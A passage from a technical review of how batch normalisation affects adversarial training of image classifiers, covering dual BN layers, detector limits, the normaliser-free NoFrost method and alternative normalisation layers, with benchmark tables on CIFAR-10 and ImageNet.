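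Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence that clean and adversarial images form two domains. Xie and Yuille computed their two sets of statistics using different scales and shifts, which affect the statistics of later layers. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used the same parameters for both kinds of image, the statistics were almost the same. In an ordinarily trained network, an attack of size 16/255 changed the statistics about as much as random noise of that size. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6% with the noise and to zero with the attack.

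Even swapping the statistics during training, so that adversarial images were normalised with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial ones, gave a robust accuracy of 22.4% at 16/255, about the same as normal dual BN. This is encouraging for Sridhar and colleagues' proposal, though the procedure is not quite the same.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an explanation based on two tasks instead of two domains. They argue that clean accuracy and robustness compete for the same weights, and that separate parameters let the network become two different classifiers. They support this with a network that has a single set of batch normalisation layers and separates only the final classification layer. At 16/255, it reached 16.5% robust accuracy, capturing most of the gain from dual BN.

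The two-task view may also explain why batch normalisation did so little harm with TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and adversarial images. Adding such a penalty to mixed training with fully shared layers raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 0.48% to 23.60% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86%. The penalty might not work as well on ImageNet, where Xie and Yuille gained only 2.1 points from a similar one.

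*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) used dual BN on medical images. As the training attack grew stronger, the learned scales shrank in the adversarial BN layers but did not change in the clean ones. This is what one would expect if the scales help to suppress perturbations.

### Choosing a layer at test time

Dual BN produces two classifiers, so the user has to choose one for each image. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' network at 8/255, the clean layers had 94.91% clean accuracy but only 0.10% robust accuracy, while the adversarial layers had 82.77% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy. The network can achieve both 94.91% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy only if the user already knows which images an attacker has altered.

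A detector could make the choice, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that building a reliable one is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly classifies a clean image $x$, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. An attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, we can search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that it accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is that close. Any such image is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector classifies it correctly. A detector that works at distance $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is equally robust at $\epsilon/2$, although the search may take too long to be practical.

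If a detector for the network above caught every harmful attack at 8/255 and sent all clean images to the clean layers, it would imply a classifier with 94.91% robust accuracy at 4/255. The highest robust accuracy Tramèr could cite at 4/255, without extra data, was about 79%. He checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. An imperfect detector could still be useful, since some of its mistakes would be harmless.

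In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020), Liu, Tang and colleagues trained a small network, or gate, at each layer to estimate the kind of image being processed. The layer then averages the outputs of its branches, weighted by these estimates. They used four branches, one for clean images and one for each of three ways of measuring the size of an attack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached 80.7% clean accuracy and 49.9% under maximum-norm attacks of size 0.03, compared with 84.2% and 42.1% for training on that type of attack alone. They report that attacks aimed at the gates did not lower robustness. But the gates became less accurate in deeper layers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right branch. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses a similar weighting for video, in which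 a single detector sets the weights.

Rebuffi and colleagues avoid choosing between the clean and adversarial parameters by averaging them into a single network. Changing how much each set counts in the average smoothly trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but no setting achieves the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy together.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that using the clean statistics for every image is another option at 8/255, which avoids having to choose between the two sets. When clean and adversarial images had separate statistics but shared everything else, this gave 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, the same method left no robustness.

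The problem remains in more recent designs. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train a small network that turns a stated attack size into a scale and shift for each channel. Their ResNet-18 reached 93.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when set for no attack, and 45.16% accuracy under PGD when set for 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 gave 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% under PGD. Hou and Liu's results still depend on the user knowing the attack size in advance.

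### Which statistics to use while generating attacks

Even without clean images in the loss, anyone implementing adversarial training has to choose which statistics batch normalisation uses while attacks are generated. In training mode, it uses the statistics of the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages, as it will at test time. Training mode also updates the stored averages at every PGD step, using half-finished adversarial images.

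*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two modes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with six architectures. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. With TRADES, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy in most settings, and its largest gain in robust accuracy was 1.1 points.

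These effects are smaller than those of other settings. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode because it keeps half-finished adversarial images out of the stored averages.

Xie and Yuille got a larger gain by changing the statistics used during training. In their ImageNet network trained only on adversarial images, the variances of individual batches had not converged to the stored averages by the end of training. Training with the stored averages instead of the batch statistics for the last ten epochs raised accuracy under attack by 3.0 points, to 42.2%.

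Pang and colleagues' results also offer a comparison for dual BN, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues followed their recommended settings. A ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images alone, with evaluation mode, had 83.48% clean accuracy and 48.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. The dual-BN network scored 82.77% and 46.19% with its adversarial layers. The comparison is rough because Pang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. Still, it suggests that on CIFAR-10, adding clean images to training doesn't help if the adversarial layers have to be used for every image.

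## What happens when batch normalisation is removed

Separate batch normalisation layers leave the user to choose between two classifiers. Wang and colleagues avoided this choice by removing batch normalisation. Their method, NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training), trains a single network on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. It had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the adversarially trained networks with batch normalisation in the paper's main tables. But nearly all of those networks also had clean images in their training loss, and batch normalisation does worst under that kind of training.

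### Training a residual network without normalisation

NoFrost uses a design that Brock, De and Smith (2021) developed for ordinary training in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*. The design controls the size of the signals by scaling each residual block:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+\alpha f_\ell(x_\ell/\beta_\ell).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the block's input, $f_\ell$ is the computation inside the block, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how much the block adds. The divisor $\beta_\ell$ is the expected standard deviation of $x_\ell$ at the start of training. We can calculate it in advance because $f_\ell$ preserves variance, so each block adds about $\alpha^2$ to the variance. With $\alpha=1$ and an initial variance of 1, the variance after three blocks is 4, so the next block divides its input by 2.

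Scaling the blocks is not enough, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive average. A filter multiplies these outputs by its weights and adds them up. The weights of any one filter rarely average exactly zero, even if they are drawn from a distribution with mean zero, so the filter's output has a constant offset. If the inputs to the ReLUs are Gaussian, this offset is typically about two thirds of the output's standard deviation, however many inputs the filter has. The offsets build up from block to block and make deep networks unstable.

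Scaled weight standardisation removes them. If filter $i$ has $N$ inputs and weights $W_{ij}$ with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the network uses the adjusted weights

$$\hat W_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N}.$$

Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe $N$ as the batch size. The adjusted weights sum to zero, so adding a constant to every input no longer affects the output. The network recalculates these weights at every training step. The constant $\gamma=\sqrt2/\sqrt{1-1/\pi}\approx1.71$ makes up for the variance lost in the ReLU.

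In a plain network with random weights, batch normalisation needs the same gain of 1.71 after each ReLU. At the start of training, the normaliser-free design therefore amplifies perturbations inside a block about as much as batch normalisation. The two differ later in training because batch normalisation can change its gain, while the formula fixes the length of each filter's weight vector at 1.71.

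The network needs both block scaling and weight standardisation. According to *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021), the training loss diverges when an ordinary residual network uses scaled weight standardisation without block scaling. Using both, Brock and colleagues trained networks of up to 288 layers to about the same ImageNet accuracy as batch-normalised ones, or better.

### NoFrost on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-26 and ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with ten-step PGD attacks of size 8/255 and equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. For comparison, they trained batch-normalised networks on mixed batches, with TRADES at a penalty weight of 1, and with TRADES-FAT, a variant that stops its training attacks early. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

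| Training | ResNet-26, clean | PGD | AutoAttack | ResNet-50, clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with BN | 72.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mixed batches, with BN | 52.65 | 10.55 | 3.78 | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| TRADES, with BN | 39.64 | 9.94 | 3.54 | 49.25 | 14.80 | 6.66 |
| TRADES-FAT, with BN | 55.65 | 11.91 | 4.63 | 60.52 | 11.67 | 3.87 |
| NoFrost | 70.13 | 12.24 | 5.04 | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

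The AutoAttack figures come from only two of its four attacks, the two versions of PGD. This probably matters little. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) added the other two attacks when testing seven adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and none of the maximum-norm results changed.

In mixed-batch training of ResNet-50, removing batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by almost 15 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by half. With ordinary training, the same normaliser-free network had a clean accuracy of 75.02% but no robustness to PGD, so the design alone does not protect against attacks of this size. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by only 1 point. The lead on ResNet-26 is small but much larger than the variation between runs. Over three runs, NoFrost's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation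 of 0.09 points.

The PGD results exaggerate how robust NoFrost is. Its PGD accuracy with ResNet-50 is 23.56% in the paper's abstract and 22.45% in the table, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half of either figure. Adding momentum to PGD's steps lowered the accuracy of the batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 13.57% to 10.28%, as a stronger attack should, but NoFrost's accuracy under that attack was 36.11%, higher than under PGD. Some gradient attacks evidently work badly on the normaliser-free network, so the AutoAttack comparison deserves more weight.

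Much of NoFrost's gain comes from classifying more images correctly before the attack. On ResNet-26, 7.2% of correct predictions withstood AutoAttack with mixed-batch training, both with batch normalisation and without it. On ResNet-50 the share was 12.6% for NoFrost, 10.5% for the batch-normalised network and 13.5% for TRADES. (NoFrost also gets some harder images right, which probably lowers its share.)

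Wang and colleagues also compared NoFrost with a ResNet-26 that had separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. They took a weighted average of the class scores from the two sets of layers and varied the weights. With only the clean layers, the ResNet-26 had 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness to the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack. With nine tenths of the weight on the adversarial layers, it had 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% accuracy under that attack. NoFrost had 70.13% and 6.34%, so it was 13 points more accurate on clean images at about the same robustness, and the user did not have to choose a weighting.

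An extended version of NoFrost was trained on two more kinds of image. One was made by passing pictures through an image-processing network with randomly disturbed weights, and the other by changes such as colour distortion that make texture less useful. On ResNet-26, this version did best on every robustness test, including corrupted images and sketches. On ResNet-50, it was 3 points behind one rival on corrupted images but ahead on the other robustness tests. A batch-normalised network trained on the same four kinds of image did worst in most tests, which supports the idea that batch normalisation works poorly with mixed data.

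### Margins and smoothness

To explain the gain, Wang and colleagues measured three properties of their ResNet-26 networks on 500 validation images from ten classes. The first, decision margin, is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The second, boundary thickness, is measured along the straight line from a clean image to an attacked version that the network puts in a different class. It is the length of the part of that line where the original class's probability exceeds the new class's by between 0 and 0.75. The third, smoothness, is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which is lower for a smoother network.

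| Network | Decision margin | Boundary thickness | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, mixed batches | 0.324 | 17.5 | 4.93 |
| Separate BN layers | 0.314 | 13.8 | 1.12 |
| NoFrost | 0.470 | 31.5 | 3.00 |

NoFrost improves on ordinary batch normalisation in all three measures, but they explain less than they seem to. The margin is negative for misclassified images, so better clean accuracy raises the average margin even if no correct prediction becomes harder to change. The network with separate layers had by far the lowest divergence, yet it was no more robust than NoFrost. All three measures also depend on the network's confidence, which can change without moving any decision boundary.

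### Whether removing the layer caused the gain

Wang and colleagues attribute NoFrost's advantage to the difficulty of describing clean and adversarial images with one set of statistics. This explanation cannot be tested properly from their main tables, which include no batch-normalised network trained only on full-strength adversarial images. Xie and Yuille nearly doubled a batch-normalised ResNet-152's accuracy under attack by removing the clean images from its training. That relative gain is larger than NoFrost's, though they used a larger perturbation size and a different attack.

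The TRADES baselines were probably weak too, because their penalty weight of 1 was far below the usual 6.

An appendix to the NoFrost paper does include batch-normalised networks trained on adversarial images alone, at smaller attack sizes. These networks used FastAT and FreeAT, two methods meant to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. The table compares them with two ResNet-50s from other papers, both trained more fully. Salman and colleagues trained the first, which *RobArch* reports. Croce and Hein trained the second, which uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. All results are for attacks of size 4/255.

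| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAT, with BN | 55.45% | 31.67% | PGD |
| FreeAT, with BN | 60.21% | 31.88% | PGD |
| NoFrost | 66.05% | 36.05% | PGD |
| Salman and colleagues, with BN | 63.87% | 34.96% | AutoAttack |
| Croce and Hein, with BN and GELU | 68.9% | 36.7% | AutoAttack |

NoFrost clearly outperforms the two low-compute methods. But its accuracy under PGD is only 1.1 points above the accuracy of Salman and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, and AutoAttack would probably lower NoFrost's score by more than that. The GELU network has higher clean accuracy than NoFrost, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than NoFrost's under the weaker PGD attack. This comparison is imperfect because Croce and Hein used a different optimiser, started from an ordinarily trained network and tested on only 1,000 images. Still, it shows that a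 ResNet-50 can keep batch normalisation and be at least as accurate and robust as NoFrost at this attack size.

Sridhar and colleagues had already made the missing comparison on a smaller scale, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Removing batch normalisation raised robust accuracy in mixed-batch training but lowered it in training on adversarial images alone. Their unnormalised network had no weight standardisation, so removing batch normalisation can help in mixed-batch training without it. Their results suggest that NoFrost's advantage could shrink or disappear if both networks were trained only on adversarial images.

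*RobArch* removed some of the batch normalisation layers from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with adversarial images alone. Each block of a ResNet-50 has three such layers. Removing the first raised accuracy under PGD from 30.43% to 31.61%, removing the second raised it to 31.34%, and removing the third lowered it to 29.59%. Removing two gave no further benefit. The networks were trained for only 15 epochs on one-step attacks, but the small differences suggest that removing a few batch normalisation layers has little effect in this setting.

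Besides removing batch normalisation, NoFrost also adds weight standardisation, which limits the size of the weights, and block scaling, which limits how much each block adds. Either could affect robustness. In a possible example from Croce and Hein, adding Layer Scale (learned multipliers on each block's output) to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, raised its robust accuracy from 36.5% to 37.9%.

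As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in ResNet-26 with instance normalisation, which never mixes statistics from different images. Mixed-batch training then gave 56.78% clean accuracy and 11.06% under PGD, compared with 52.65% and 10.55% with batch normalisation. These gains are about a quarter of NoFrost's in clean accuracy and 30% of NoFrost's under PGD. If mixing statistics were the whole problem, instance normalisation should have helped more, unless it has drawbacks of its own.

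Two further experiments would distinguish between these explanations. The first is to train the batch-normalised and normaliser-free ResNet-50s on adversarial images alone at 8/255. If the normaliser-free network lost its lead, the problem would be combining batch normalisation with clean images. The second is to add weight standardisation and block scaling to a network that keeps batch normalisation. If this network matched NoFrost, shared statistics could not be the main cause.

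Varying the mixing weight for each network and comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy would also help. Wang and colleagues used a weight of one half throughout and left the search for a better value to later work. A shared setting can favour one design, as with the penalty weight for wide networks.

No published work seems to have replicated NoFrost's ImageNet results. Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing batch normalisation as NoFrost does reduces robustness against stronger attacks, citing an issue raised in NoFrost's code repository. In Wang and colleagues' own tables, NoFrost's lead narrows under AutoAttack but remains.

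### Other normalisation layers

Replacing batch normalisation with another normalisation layer is a smaller change than removing it. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared batch and instance normalisation in adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Croce and Hein converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt step by step, and one step replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, under AutoAttack for Huang, Lu and colleagues' networks and under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD for Croce and Hein's.

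| Dataset | Replacement | Clean, BN | Clean, replacement | Robust, BN | Robust, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Instance | 85.11 | 85.34 | 51.43 | 49.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Instance | 55.77 | 56.56 | 25.35 | 22.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Instance | 42.09 | 17.25 | 16.25 | 8.18 |
| ImageNet | Layer | 64.6 | 62.6 | 31.5 | 34.0 |

Instance normalisation lowered robust accuracy on all three smaller datasets. In *RobArch*, it made a ResNet-50 extremely hard to train on ImageNet and reduced accuracy under PGD from 30.43% to 8.54%. Its own drawbacks may therefore have hidden part of the benefit of separating the statistics in Wang and colleagues' control.

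Group normalisation scored 55.82% under PGD on CIFAR-10, slightly above batch normalisation's 55.36%, although Huang, Lu and colleagues ranked batch normalisation first overall.

Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 in Croce and Hein's experiment. They trained each network for only 16 epochs. They also tested it on only 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The effect may also depend on the architecture, because the network already had several features of ConvNeXt when they changed the normalisation. *Batch Group Normalization* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained WideResNet had a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 64.1% with layer normalisation and 72.09% with batch normalisation.

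### What the strongest robust networks use

Many of the most robust ImageNet networks are transformers or ConvNeXts, which normally use layer normalisation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives results for four networks trained at 4/255:

| Network | Normalisation | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Batch | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
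| ViT-B/16 | Layer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Layer | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Layer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The networks with layer normalisation are larger and were trained for longer with stronger image augmentation, so the table is weak evidence about normalisation itself. Singh and colleagues kept a small ConvNeXt unchanged, including its layer normalisation, and improved only its training. Starting from an ordinarily trained network instead of random weights raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 41.6%. Heavy augmentation then raised it to 46.5%, and extending training from 50 to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%. The total gain of 11.5 points is larger than the gap between ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16.

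Layer normalisation does not guarantee stable adversarial training either. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation and random starting weights. In *RobArch*, small Swin and ConvNeXt networks had no robustness after the short training that worked for ResNets, possibly because the optimiser and learning rate did not suit them.

A network with batch normalisation can be nearly as robust as a ConvNeXt of similar size. Croce and Hein modified a ResNet-50 by splitting the image into patches in the first layer, using GELU, and filtering each channel separately in wider blocks. After 100 epochs of adversarial training, it scored 44.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 46.2% for the ConvNeXt and 36.7% for a ResNet-50 with only the GELU change. DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size trained by another group, scored 35.6%. The changes other than GELU therefore added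 7.3 points without altering the normalisation.

The most robust networks to date all use normalisation, but not all of the same type. On CIFAR-10, the leading WideResNet-94-16 uses batch normalisation and is only just ahead of a transformer with layer normalisation. On ImageNet, Swin-L and the more robust ViT-g both use layer normalisation.

Newer normaliser-free designs may be worth testing for robustness. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer in a transformer with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. For positive $\alpha$, the slope of this function never exceeds $\alpha$, so it cannot amplify a perturbation by more than that factor. Layer normalisation has no such fixed limit, because it divides by the standard deviation of its current inputs, which can be very small. It is an open question whether this difference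 makes a network more robust, and adversarially training otherwise identical transformers could answer it.
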